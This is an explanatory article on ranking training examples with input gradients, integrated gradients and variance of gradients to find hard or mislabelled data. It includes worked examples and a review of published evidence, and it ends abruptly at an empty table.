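# Ranking training examples with saliency maps and input gradients, with and without access to the model's weights

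## What do saliency maps and integrated gradients measure?

A saliency map shows which parts of an input most strongly affect a neural network's output. For a photograph, it scores each pixel using a derivative, which measures how fast the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Researchers also use these derivatives to rank the examples in a dataset, so that people can look first at the ones that are hard for a model, memorised by it, or mislabelled.

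Ranking training examples is useful because modern datasets are too large for people to inspect in full. The ImageNet collection used in a 2013 image-recognition contest had 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Looking at each image for ten seconds would take a person more than 3,300 hours, and a random sample of a thousand would mostly contain ordinary pictures. In *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020) describe the scale of modern datasets as one of the biggest bottlenecks for human auditing. They propose using a score computed from gradients to select a small subset for people to check.

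### Two gradients of one network

A training example is an input paired with the label or target text that the model should learn to produce for it. The input consists of features, such as the pixel values of an image or the tokens of a text. A token is a word or piece of a word, which the model converts into a list of numbers called an embedding. A classifier combines the features with its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to compute one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The loss is a single number that measures how far these probabilities are from the label, and it is small when the correct label has a high probability.

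A model's output depends on the input's features and the model's weights, and one can differentiate with respect to either while holding the other fixed. The input gradient is the set of derivatives of the model's output or loss with respect to the features of one input. The parameter gradient is the set of derivatives of the loss on one example with respect to the weights. Training uses the parameter gradient to move the weights a little at each step in the direction that lowers the loss.

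In a model with one feature $x$, one weight $w$ and the output $S = wx$, the derivative with respect to the feature is $w$ and the derivative with respect to the weight is $x$. If $w = 3$ and $x = 0.5$, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, while raising the weight by 0.01 raises it by 0.005. Both derivatives are called gradients, so they are easy to confuse. Agarwal and colleagues motivate their score by the "gradient updates" of training, which come from parameter gradients, but compute it from input gradients.

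### The saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a case where the answer is obvious. Suppose the logit of class $c$ for an image $I$ were a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. Then the size of a pixel's weight would say how much that pixel matters to the class. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum over its whole range, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

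$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The vector $w$ is the input gradient. The saliency of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in $w$. In a colour image, each pixel has three entries, and Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. A small change to a pixel with high saliency changes the logit a lot.

They differentiated the logit rather than the softmax probability because of a related experiment, in which they generated images that maximise a class. The probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, so it is a less clear target than the logit.

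There is decent evidence that the gradient carries information about an object's position. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on image labels alone, with no information about where in the picture the object was, then used its saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their method had an error of 46.4%, with five guesses allowed per image. The winning system, which was trained on object locations, had an error of 29.9%, and the group's own 2012 entry, also trained on locations, had 50.0%. The 2013 result also depended on a colour-segmentation step, because the maps often highlight only the most distinctive part of an object and the highlighted area had to be extended over the rest of it.

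Because saliency maps use the absolute value of the gradient, a bright pixel may be evidence for the class or against it. For this reason, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left saliency maps out of their comparison of methods in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

### From sensitivity to contribution

Gradient times input keeps the sign of each derivative and multiplies the derivative by its feature's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, observed that this multiplication makes the maps noticeably clearer. They explained that the product $x_i \cdot \partial S/\partial x_i$ is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the feature were set to zero.

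For text, the features are embeddings, so the product becomes a dot product. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) take the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's embedding, take its dot product with the embedding and flip the sign. They compute the loss against the model's predicted label, even when it is wrong, because they want to explain the prediction. Tokens that support the prediction get positive scores, and tokens that count against it get negative scores.

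An example from Ancona and colleagues shows that the plain gradient and gradient times input can rank features in opposite orders. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar should go into the second. But if the person has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributes \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second contributes \$10,000. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. The gradient is a local measure of how the output responds to small changes in the current input. Ancona and colleagues call gradient times input a global measure, meaning that it measures the effect of a feature's presence compared with some reference, in this case zero.

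The global measure is exact for a linear model, but for a deep network it still depends on the slope at a single point, which can be very misleading.

### Saturation, and the integral that repairs it

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature network that shows the trouble:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises with slope 1 from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$. Yet the output has increased from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the only feature that could have caused the increase.

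This is called saturation, and it occurs in real networks as well as toy functions. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of sigmoid and tanh gates in recurrent networks, which are nearly flat at high and low inputs even when those inputs matter a great deal. A gradient near zero can therefore mean either that the feature is irrelevant or that it has already had its full effect.

Integrated gradients, the remedy of Sundararajan and colleagues, average the slope over a whole journey. Choose a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of signal. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$, collect the input gradient along the way, and multiply the average for each feature by the distance that the feature has travelled:

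$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the point on the path is $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The integral is $\tfrac12$ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the rise in $f$.

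The match is no accident. As $\alpha$ grows, $F$ changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, and integrating a rate of change gives the total change. Hence

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

a property that goes by the name of completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. It also gives a practical check. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. Their translation model, being more strongly nonlinear, took 100 to 1,000.

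Integrated gradients depend heavily on the baseline. The baseline is usually a black picture for images and an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no actual word, for text. Sundararajan and colleagues ask that the model's score at the baseline be close to zero and that the baseline contain nothing recognisable. Even a good baseline affects the result, because each attribution includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero, even if the network relies heavily on it to recognise a black cat.

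Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the total among the features. Take $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline at $(0, 0)$ and the input at $(1, 3)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assign all of this increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the whole straight path from baseline to input. Another method, from the economics of cost-sharing, changes one feature at a time and averages over the possible orders, which assigns half to each feature. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

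They argued that the straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides four new sets of axioms that do uniquely identify the method. Work that uses other paths, such as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), still takes the straight path as its starting point.

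Attribution methods give each feature a single number, which can't record how features interact. As a result, the attributions of a group of features may not add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. Ancona and colleagues proved that neither integrated gradients nor the other global methods they studied can make the two match for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly.

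The maps can still expose real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues found that, in a model that sorts questions by answer type, the word "charles" had become a trigger for the "yes or no" type.

### What it takes to compute them

All of these methods need the input gradient, and the standard way to get it is backpropagation. The network first runs forward, layer by layer, and the computer stores the intermediate values. It then works backwards from the output, and at each layer it multiplies what it has so far by the derivative of that layer. In a network with three layers of one unit each, where $f$ is the nonlinear function and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the stored values that enter it, the result is

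$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} = w_3 \cdot f'(z_2) \cdot w_2 \cdot f'(z_1) \cdot w_1$$

With many units per layer, each path from the feature to the output has a product of this kind, and the derivative is the sum of these products. The derivative with respect to a weight in the last layer uses hardly any of this chain, but the derivative with respect to the input uses every layer, so someone who cannot see one of the layers cannot complete the product.

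Computing these gradients takes modest compute for someone who can see all the model's weights. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) explains that a single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the input. A saliency map takes one such pass. Integrated gradients take one per point on the path, so using 300 points would require 360 million passes for the 1.2 million ImageNet images.

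The usual terms for levels of access to a model come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, internal activations and gradients. Grey-box access covers the range between the two, where a user gets some internal information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes logits and the log-probabilities of output tokens as grey-box access, and full access to gradients as white-box. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement that lets outsiders run computations of their choice on a model, including gradient computations, without being able to copy its weights.

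Papers differ on whether white-box access includes access to the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that white-box access typically leaves it out, and Casper and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of access. Treating it separately is more useful for ranking examples, because a person may own a dataset but have only black-box access to the model. This is fairly common with the most capable systems, since outside parties often get a black-box interface and whatever else the developer chooses to grant, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

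### One input at a time

Even with full access to the model, a saliency map does not rank training examples. Agarwal and colleagues note that such a map typically explains one prediction of a trained model. It compares the features of a single input, such as the pixels in a photograph, while ranking requires comparing inputs with one another.

Common ways of normalizing a saliency map can remove the information needed to compare examples. Han and colleagues rescale the token scores of each sentence so that their absolute values add up to 1. That makes sense for highlighting words, but it gives every sentence the same total, whether the sentence is easy or hard. Summing integrated gradients doesn't help either, because by completeness the sum is just the model's output minus its output at the baseline, which can be computed without gradients.

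## How does a map over features become one score per example?

Ranking the examples in a dataset by their gradients requires deciding which of the model's outputs to differentiate, how to combine the gradients across features into one number, when during training to measure them, and whether to compare each example with the whole dataset or only with its own class. Any of these decisions can change the ranking.

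*Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) breaks down methods for finding label errors in a similar way. A probe computes a number for each example from a trained model. A method can repeat this over several models or checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and combine the results with a sum, a variance or some other rule. Of the more than two dozen published methods that fit this scheme, only variance of gradients (VoG) uses the input gradient as its probe. Most of the others use something simpler, such as the loss or whether the prediction is correct. Because these simpler probes take less compute, an input-gradient score needs to find something that they miss.

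### Four examples in a small model

A logistic model with two features is small enough to work through by hand. It has weights $w = (1, 2)$ and computes the logit $z = x_1 + 2x_2$, which it turns into a probability of label 1 by $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Take four examples, all labelled 1: A = (2, 1), B = (0.5, 0), C = (−2, −1) and D = (4.5, −2). The loss on each is $L = -\log p$, and differentiating gives four candidates for a score:

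$$\nabla_x z = w, \qquad \nabla_x L = -(1-p)\,w, \qquad \mathrm{tr}\,\nabla_x^2 L = p(1-p)\,\|w\|^2, \qquad \nabla_w L = -(1-p)\,x$$

The third expression is the trace of the Hessian, a simple summary of the loss's curvature that adds up the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each feature. For the gradients, the table lists the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

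| Example | Logit | Probability of label 1 | Logit input gradient | Loss input gradient | Trace of loss Hessian in the input | Parameter gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1) | 4 | 0.98 | 2.24 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| B = (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 2.24 | 0.84 | 1.18 | 0.19 |
| C = (−2, −1) | −4 | 0.02 | 2.24 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 2.20 |
| D = (4.5, −2) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 2.24 | 0.84 | 1.18 | 1.86 |

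The logit gradient gives all four examples the same score, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere. VoG would also tie them, since all four share the same weights at any checkpoint. In a deep network, logit gradients can therefore differ between examples only because the network is nonlinear. Those differences could help identify wrong labels because, as George and colleagues argue, a model needs a narrow spike with steep sides in its decision function to fit one wrong label among correctly labelled neighbours.

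Ranking by the norm of the loss gradient puts C first, because the model gives C's label a probability of only 0.02. The norm is $\sqrt{5}(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the example's label, so ranking by the loss produces the same order without computing a gradient.

Ranking by curvature puts B and D on top, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$. The label doesn't appear in that expression, so A and C get the same score, even though the model is confidently right on A and confidently wrong on C. This is a limitation of the linear model. If the logit has nonzero second derivatives with respect to the input, the Hessian gains a second term that depends on the label.

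Only the parameter gradient separates B from D. The model makes the same prediction for both, but D's feature vector is about ten times as long. Each weight's derivative is proportional to the value of its feature, so a training step on D would move the weights about ten times as far as a step on B. Ranking by the parameter gradient gives the order C, D, B, A.

### Logit or loss

The factor $(1-p)$ in the small model has a counterpart in classifiers with many classes. Let $z_k$ be the logit of class $k$, $p_k$ its softmax probability and $y$ the label. The derivative of the usual classification loss, $-\log p_y$, is $p_y - 1$ with respect to the label's logit and $p_k$ with respect to each other logit, a standard result that *The Z-loss* (2016) restates. The chain rule multiplies each of these by the input gradient of the logit in question:

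$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x z_k = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

The second step uses the fact that the probabilities of the other classes add up to $1 - p_y$. For the same reason,

$$\|\nabla_x L\| \le (1 - p_y)\,\max_{k \neq y}\|\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\|$$

If the model gives the label a probability of 0.999, the loss gradient is at most a thousandth of the largest difference between two logit gradients. Loss gradients therefore shrink on examples that the model fits confidently, unless the logits grow steeper just as fast. The probabilities $p_k$ in the formula are available from the output alone, so the gradient adds information about how steeply the label's logit and the other logits diverge around the input.

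This shrinkage can hide label errors. A large network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. By the end of training, it may give a mislabelled example's wrong label a probability close to 1, so that example's loss gradient is also small. People who use gradients to construct inputs that fool a classifier have the same problem. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the gradient is zero when the softmax output equals 1, and that a practical solution is to differentiate the logits.

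But logit gradients have their own weakness, described in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020). Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes no probability, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels in the softmax. The loss and its gradient don't change either, since the formula above depends only on differences between logits. The gradient of each logit, however, changes by $\nabla_x g$, which can be anything.

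The small model can be written as a softmax over two classes, with logit $z$ for label 1 and logit 0 for label 0. Adding $x_1^2$ to both logits leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged for every input, but the norm of the logit gradient for label 1 becomes 5.39 for A, 2.83 for B, 3.61 for C and 10.20 for D. The four examples were tied before the change, and now D ranks first.

Srinivas and Fleuret show that such arbitrary gradients are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. They suggest that the logits of trained networks partly capture which inputs are typical of each class. In their experiments, training that strengthened this property made the gradients more structured and more useful as explanations. They also show that loss gradients can differ a lot between models with similar losses, so switching to the loss doesn't fully solve the problem. One could instead differentiate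 the label's logit minus the largest other logit. Any function added to both logits cancels, and the factor $1 - p_y$ doesn't appear.

VoG can use the logit of either the true or the predicted class. With the predicted class, it can rank unlabeled data, but a wrong label can then affect the score only through what the model learned from it in training.

### Combining the features

The simplest way to combine the feature scores is to add them up with their signs. For integrated gradients this wastes computation, because completeness makes the sum equal to the output minus the baseline output. If all examples share one baseline, the baseline output is the same for every example in a class, so the signed sum ranks examples within a class exactly as the output does. Across classes, the sum differs from the output by a constant for each class, and one forward pass on the baseline gives these constants.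 Integrating the gradient of the loss instead gives a ranking by loss, again shifted by a constant for each class.

Each example could have its own baseline, such as a blurred copy of the image. This may change the ranking, but the score is still the difference between two outputs, which two forward passes are enough to compute. Integrated gradients would need dozens or hundreds of backward passes to compute the same number.

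Taking absolute values before adding avoids the problem. With the baseline at (0, 0), the integrated gradients of the logit are (2, 2) for A, (0.5, 0) for B, (−2, −2) for C and (4.5, −4) for D. The signed sums are 4, 0.5, −4 and 0.5, which equal the logits. The sums of absolute values are 4, 0.5, 4 and 8.5. D now ranks first because its two features make large contributions of opposite sign, which mostly cancel in its logit of 0.5. The absolute values therefore add information that the logit lacks, but it takes an experiment to find out whether examples with conflicting features are more often difficult or mislabelled.

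A norm drops the signs too, and it depends on the size of the input. A text of 500 tokens contributes more terms than one of 20, so a sum or a norm tends to favour long texts. Dividing by the length corrects for this, but can hide the effect of one very influential token in a long document. The order of operations also matters. VoG keeps the signs when it averages the gradient over an image's three colour channels, so a strong positive entry for red cancels an equally strong negative entry for green. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the channels, which would have given that pixel a high value.

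Measures of spread, such as kurtosis, describe the shape of a map. Kurtosis is high when a few entries lie very far from the rest. Multiplying every entry of a map by ten multiplies its norm by ten but leaves its kurtosis unchanged, so ranking by norm and ranking by kurtosis can single out entirely different examples.

Another option is to measure how much of the map falls on features a person has chosen, such as the pixels inside a box around the object. Completeness fixes the total of the integrated gradients but not how much of it comes from inside the box, so the inside share would contain information that the output doesn't. However, someone would have to mark the relevant features in every example. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) computes sums inside and outside a box to see how they change when parts of the network are removed.

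One can also average over examples instead of features. *Greedy PIG* (2023), a paper on feature selection, notes that averaging integrated gradients over a whole dataset gives each feature a global score. This ranks the features but doesn't give each example a score.

### Checkpoints and classes

Loss gradients shrink as a model fits its data, so one option is to measure them early in training. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) takes this approach and proposes two scores for deciding which training examples to keep. GraNd is the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the parameters, averaged over several random initializations. EL2N is the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the label, where the label is written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class.

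The vector of probabilities minus the label is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, so EL2N is the norm of the first factor in the chain rule above, without the input gradients that follow it. EL2N therefore takes little computation. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) explains that it can use predictions logged during training, whereas GraNd needs an extra forward and backward pass for each example in each of the early epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* reports that after only a few epochs, EL2N was extremely effective at identifying the examples that matter for performance on new data.

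An early score is harder to define for a pre-trained model, since most of the weights are no longer random. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022) adapts GraNd to a pre-trained language model by computing the gradient only for the new classifier layer on top. The score therefore ranks examples only by how much they would change that layer.

The choice of checkpoints can even reverse a ranking. Agarwal and colleagues found that examples with high VoG had low error rates when they computed the score from the first three epochs, and high error rates when they used the last three. A gradient score reported without its checkpoints is therefore hard to interpret.

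Scores are also hard to compare across classes. George and colleagues point out that examples from rare classes are often harder to predict, so most detection methods are prone to flag them as label errors. Those examples may be the most valuable in the dataset, because the model has few others to learn the class from. One remedy is to select suspicious examples class by class, and another is to rescale the scores, as VoG does by subtracting the class mean and dividing by the class standard deviation.

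Suppose scores in one class have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and scores in another have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An example with a score of 3 in the first class is two standard deviations above the class mean, while an example with a score of 1.3 in the second is three above. Rescaling scores within each class therefore ranks the second example higher, despite its lower raw score.

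Rescaling also removes any sign of a problem that affects a whole class. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments on Cifar-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a class's average score before rescaling had a correlation of 0.65 with the model's error rate on that class. If a careless annotator had labelled most of one class, the raw averages might reveal it, but the rescaled averages could not, because they are zero for every class. Someone auditing labels should probably look at both the raw and the rescaled scores.

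Most scores have an arbitrary scale, so even a good ranking doesn't show where to stop checking. George and colleagues describe a method from earlier work that helps. Before training, you move a random sample of examples into an extra, made-up class, so that their labels are certainly wrong. The scores these examples get suggest a cut-off for the rest of the data, as long as real label errors get similar scores.

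### Rankings that use integrated gradients

There are few published attempts to rank examples with integrated gradients. The closest is a method by Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, which compares the features that matter to a model with the features that matter to a person. Let $S$ be the set of features that a saliency method selects and $G$ the set that a person has marked. Boggust and colleagues compute three scores per example:

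$$\frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|}$$

Three scores compare the features the model used with the features a person marked. The first is the share of the model's features that the person also marked, the second is the share of the person's features that the model used, and the third measures how similar the two sets are. An analyst can sort a dataset by any of these scores. Combining them with whether the prediction was correct gives eight categories, such as correct predictions made for reasons that a person wouldn't recognise.

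Boggust and colleagues used integrated gradients on beer reviews, with a model that predicts a reviewer's rating for aroma. They added words to $S$ in order of attribution, highest first, until the model could make its original prediction from those words with 85% confidence. In one correctly predicted review, $S$ included the word "zilch", which referred to the beer's taste rather than its aroma. In another review, the model used nearly all of the sentence about aroma and predicted a high rating. The sentence was positive, but the reviewer had rated the aroma only 0.6 out of 1. They treat such cases as a sign of imprecise labels.

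These illustrations don't measure how often the sorting finds a real error. The study's best evidence about faulty data comes from a 45-minute session in which one researcher found reviews with incomplete or incorrect annotations they had never noticed. The faults were in the sentences that people had marked, and the session used a different saliency method, sufficient input subsets. The result is encouraging for the general approach but provides little evidence about integrated gradients.

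*Interpretability-Driven Sample Selection Using Self Supervised Learning For Disease Classification And Segmentation* (Mahapatra, 2021) comes closer to a purely numerical score, though it doesn't use integrated gradients either. It describes a system for choosing which unlabelled chest X-rays a doctor should label next. The system made a saliency map for each image with a method called Deep Taylor, reduced the map to one number and sent the highest-ranked images for labelling. In the simplest version, that number was the kurtosis of the map's histogram. On 1,036 patient images, the final classifier reached an area under the curve of 0.934, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.910 when selecting the images the model was most uncertain about.

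The maps seem to have helped, since the same scores did worse when Mahapatra computed them from the X-rays themselves. But a classifier trained normally on the full training set reached only 0.864. It is odd that a model did so much better just by receiving images from that set in a chosen order, and the test set held only about 200 images. The small advantage of kurtosis over uncertainty needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

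Some evidence also weighs against using the shape of a map to find label errors. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a classifier of birds and dogs trained with 10% of its labels flipped. For the mislabelled images, several attribution methods, including integrated gradients, produced maps that looked much like those from a model trained with the correct labels. In a user study, participants rejected the mislabelled examples, but they relied on the predicted labels rather than the maps. A score based only on where the map is bright therefore looks unpromising. Other numerical scores might still work, because maps that look alike could differ in the size of their values or in details that a person wouldn't notice.

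A fair test would rank the examples in a dataset with known label errors by the absolute sum of each example's integrated gradients, then compare that ranking with rankings by the loss and by a single input gradient. None of these studies included that comparison. Until someone does it, there is little reason to spend the extra compute on integrated gradients when ranking examples.

Some papers with similar names use different methods. *Integrated Influence* (2025) uses a baseline to attribute a model's behaviour to training examples, so it is a measure of influence. *Deep Active Learning by Model Interpretability* (2020) chooses examples to label by finding regions of the input space where the network is linear, without reducing a saliency map to a score.

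Gradient saliency can also be useful in training without ranking examples. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) trains language models to solve mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers. The usual method, GRPO, gives every token of a response equal credit for the result. GRAIL multiplies each token's embedding by the input gradient of the loss on the final answer, takes the norm, and gives more credit to tokens with high values. Average accuracy over five models was about 3.6 percentage points higher than with GRPO. GRAIL standardises the logarithms of these values within each response. Before some final adjustments, the weights therefore have the same average in every response, so that average can't be used to rank responses or problems.

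## Does the variance of input gradients find hard examples?

Variance of gradients (VoG) picks out images that a network tends to get wrong, at least when the checkpoints come from late in training. The evidence that it picks out mislabelled images is much weaker, and scores that need only the model's outputs did better in later tests.

Agarwal and colleagues hypothesized that an example's gradients keep changing during training if the model has difficulty learning it, and settle early into a narrow range if it is easy. VoG measures this change by comparing the saliency maps of one image at several checkpoints.

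### How the score works

Take an image with $N$ pixels and a training run with $K$ saved checkpoints.

1. At each checkpoint $t$, differentiate the logit of the image's class with respect to each pixel $i$. Call the result $S_{ti}$.
2. For each pixel, average the gradient over the checkpoints to get $\mu_i$.
3. For each pixel, compute the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the gradient around that average.
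4. Average these standard deviations over all the pixels to get a raw score $v$.
5. Subtract the mean raw score of the image's class, $m_c$, and divide by the class's standard deviation, $s_c$.

In symbols:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t} S_{ti}, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}(S_{ti}-\mu_i)^2}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sigma_i, \qquad \mathrm{VoG} = \frac{v - m_c}{s_c}$$

Suppose an image has two pixels and we compute gradients at three checkpoints. The first pixel's gradient is 0.2, then 0.5, then 0.8, so its standard deviation is about 0.24. The second pixel's gradient is 5 every time, so its standard deviation is 0. The raw VoG score is the average of the two standard deviations, 0.12. The second pixel would be much brighter in a saliency map, but it adds nothing to VoG because its gradient never changes.

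Published versions of the formula differ in where they place the square root. An early version of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues puts it over the whole average, as in step 3, but the 2022 conference version prints it over $1/K$ alone. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024), a benchmark of 13 difficulty scores, takes the root of the whole average. *Human not in the loop* (2023), which uses VoG to order X-rays for training, repeats the conference version's formula.

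The narrower root turns step 3 into a variance multiplied by $\sqrt{K}$. The constant doesn't affect the ranking, but using a variance instead of a standard deviation can change it. For example, if the standard deviations at two pixels are 2 and 0 for image A, and 1.2 and 1.2 for image B, averaging them gives 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B, so B ranks higher. Averaging the variances gives 2.0 for A and 1.44 for B, so A ranks higher. The wider root is probably intended, but anyone reproducing published scores should check which version their code computes.

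VoG takes one backward pass per example at each checkpoint, so scoring the 1.2 million ImageNet images with three checkpoints takes 3.6 million passes. Integrated gradients with 300 points on the path would take a hundred times as many. Agarwal and colleagues compare VoG with the C-score, a difficulty measure that can require training up to 20,000 copies of a network. VoG needs only one training run if the checkpoints were saved, but users of a hosted model normally can't get them. The project page offers ready-made scores for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

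*Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) adapts the method to text by differentiating the logit with respect to the input embeddings instead of pixels. It then averages over the embeddings and normalises within each class, as before.

### Test errors and the stage of training

The first demonstration used 500 artificial points in two clusters and a small network with one hidden layer. The points nearest the boundary between the classes got the highest scores. But the appendix describes the network as linear, and a linear network would have given every point in a class the same raw score. The plotted scores differ, so the network was presumably nonlinear and the description a mistake, but the demonstration is weak evidence either way.

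In the main experiments, which used real images, Agarwal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). It reached test accuracies of 89.6% and 66.9%, respectively. On ImageNet, they trained the larger ResNet-50 to 76.7% accuracy. They describe that run as 32,000 steps of 1,024 images each, or about 90 epochs, but that many steps would make fewer than 30 passes through the data.

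They then scored the test images by VoG, sorted them into ten equal groups and plotted each group's error rate. The error rate rose with VoG on all three datasets, most clearly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and was highest in the top tenth. On ImageNet the trend was the same when they computed VoG from the logit of the predicted class, so VoG can flag likely errors in unlabelled images.

This is good evidence that VoG tracks difficulty. It is less clear that VoG adds anything to the model's own confidence, because a low probability for the predicted class is also a sign of a possible error and takes only a forward pass to compute. The same model is more accurate on images with low VoG because the hard images have been left out of the test, although Agarwal and colleagues describe this as better generalisation.

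Images with low VoG tend to show the object in the centre of a plain, often white background. Those with high VoG have cluttered backgrounds, partly hidden objects or unusual views, such as a side profile or a close-up of one part. Most of these are good photographs. Seedat and colleagues separate such atypical examples from outliers and wrong labels because they call for different treatment. A dataset may need more unusual views of magpies, for example, but not more mislabelled pictures. An auditor can't tell from a high VoG score whether an image is atypical, an outlier or mislabelled.

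On ImageNet, the relation between VoG and error reverses if the checkpoints come from the first three epochs. Agarwal and colleagues explain that easy examples dominate early updates, while hard examples dominate later ones because the model has already learned most of the easy ones. This is plausible, but it concerns updates to the weights rather than input gradients. The two may be connected because early updates mostly change the model's function around typical images, which would make the input gradients of those images change the most.

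On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the reversal appeared only when the early learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was lowered from its usual starting value of 0.1 to 0.001. "Early" therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed number of epochs. After three epochs, test accuracy was 52% for the ImageNet model and 14% for the CIFAR-100 model. Early scores can also reflect shortcuts the model uses at first. For the class "apple", the images with the lowest early VoG were disproportionately red apples.

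Late checkpoints are the safer choice for finding hard images. Agarwal and colleagues stored 32 checkpoints on ImageNet but found that as few as three from the end gave a very stable ranking. The checkpoints they released with their code come from steps 30,024, 31,275 and 32,000. Someone using a different model could first check whether error rises or falls with VoG by plotting the two on a few thousand examples with trusted labels.

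Mixing early and late checkpoints, as Agarwal and colleagues did for their plots of error by decile, measures something else again. If the two groups are the same size, the variance of a pixel's gradient over all the checkpoints is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{early}} + \sigma^2_{\text{late}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mu_{\text{early}} - \mu_{\text{late}}\right)^2$$

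The last term is large when the gradient at the end of training differs from the gradient at the start. An image can therefore get a high score even if its gradient barely changed within either stage.

### Shuffled labels

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether VoG finds memorised examples by randomly shuffling the labels of 20% of the training images and training a new network until it made no errors on the training set. The network had to memorise the wrong labels, since nothing in the images predicts them. VoG, computed at intervals throughout training, was higher on average for the shuffled examples.

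| Dataset | Correct labels, mean (standard deviation) | Shuffled labels, mean (standard deviation) | Estimated chance that a shuffled example outranks a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
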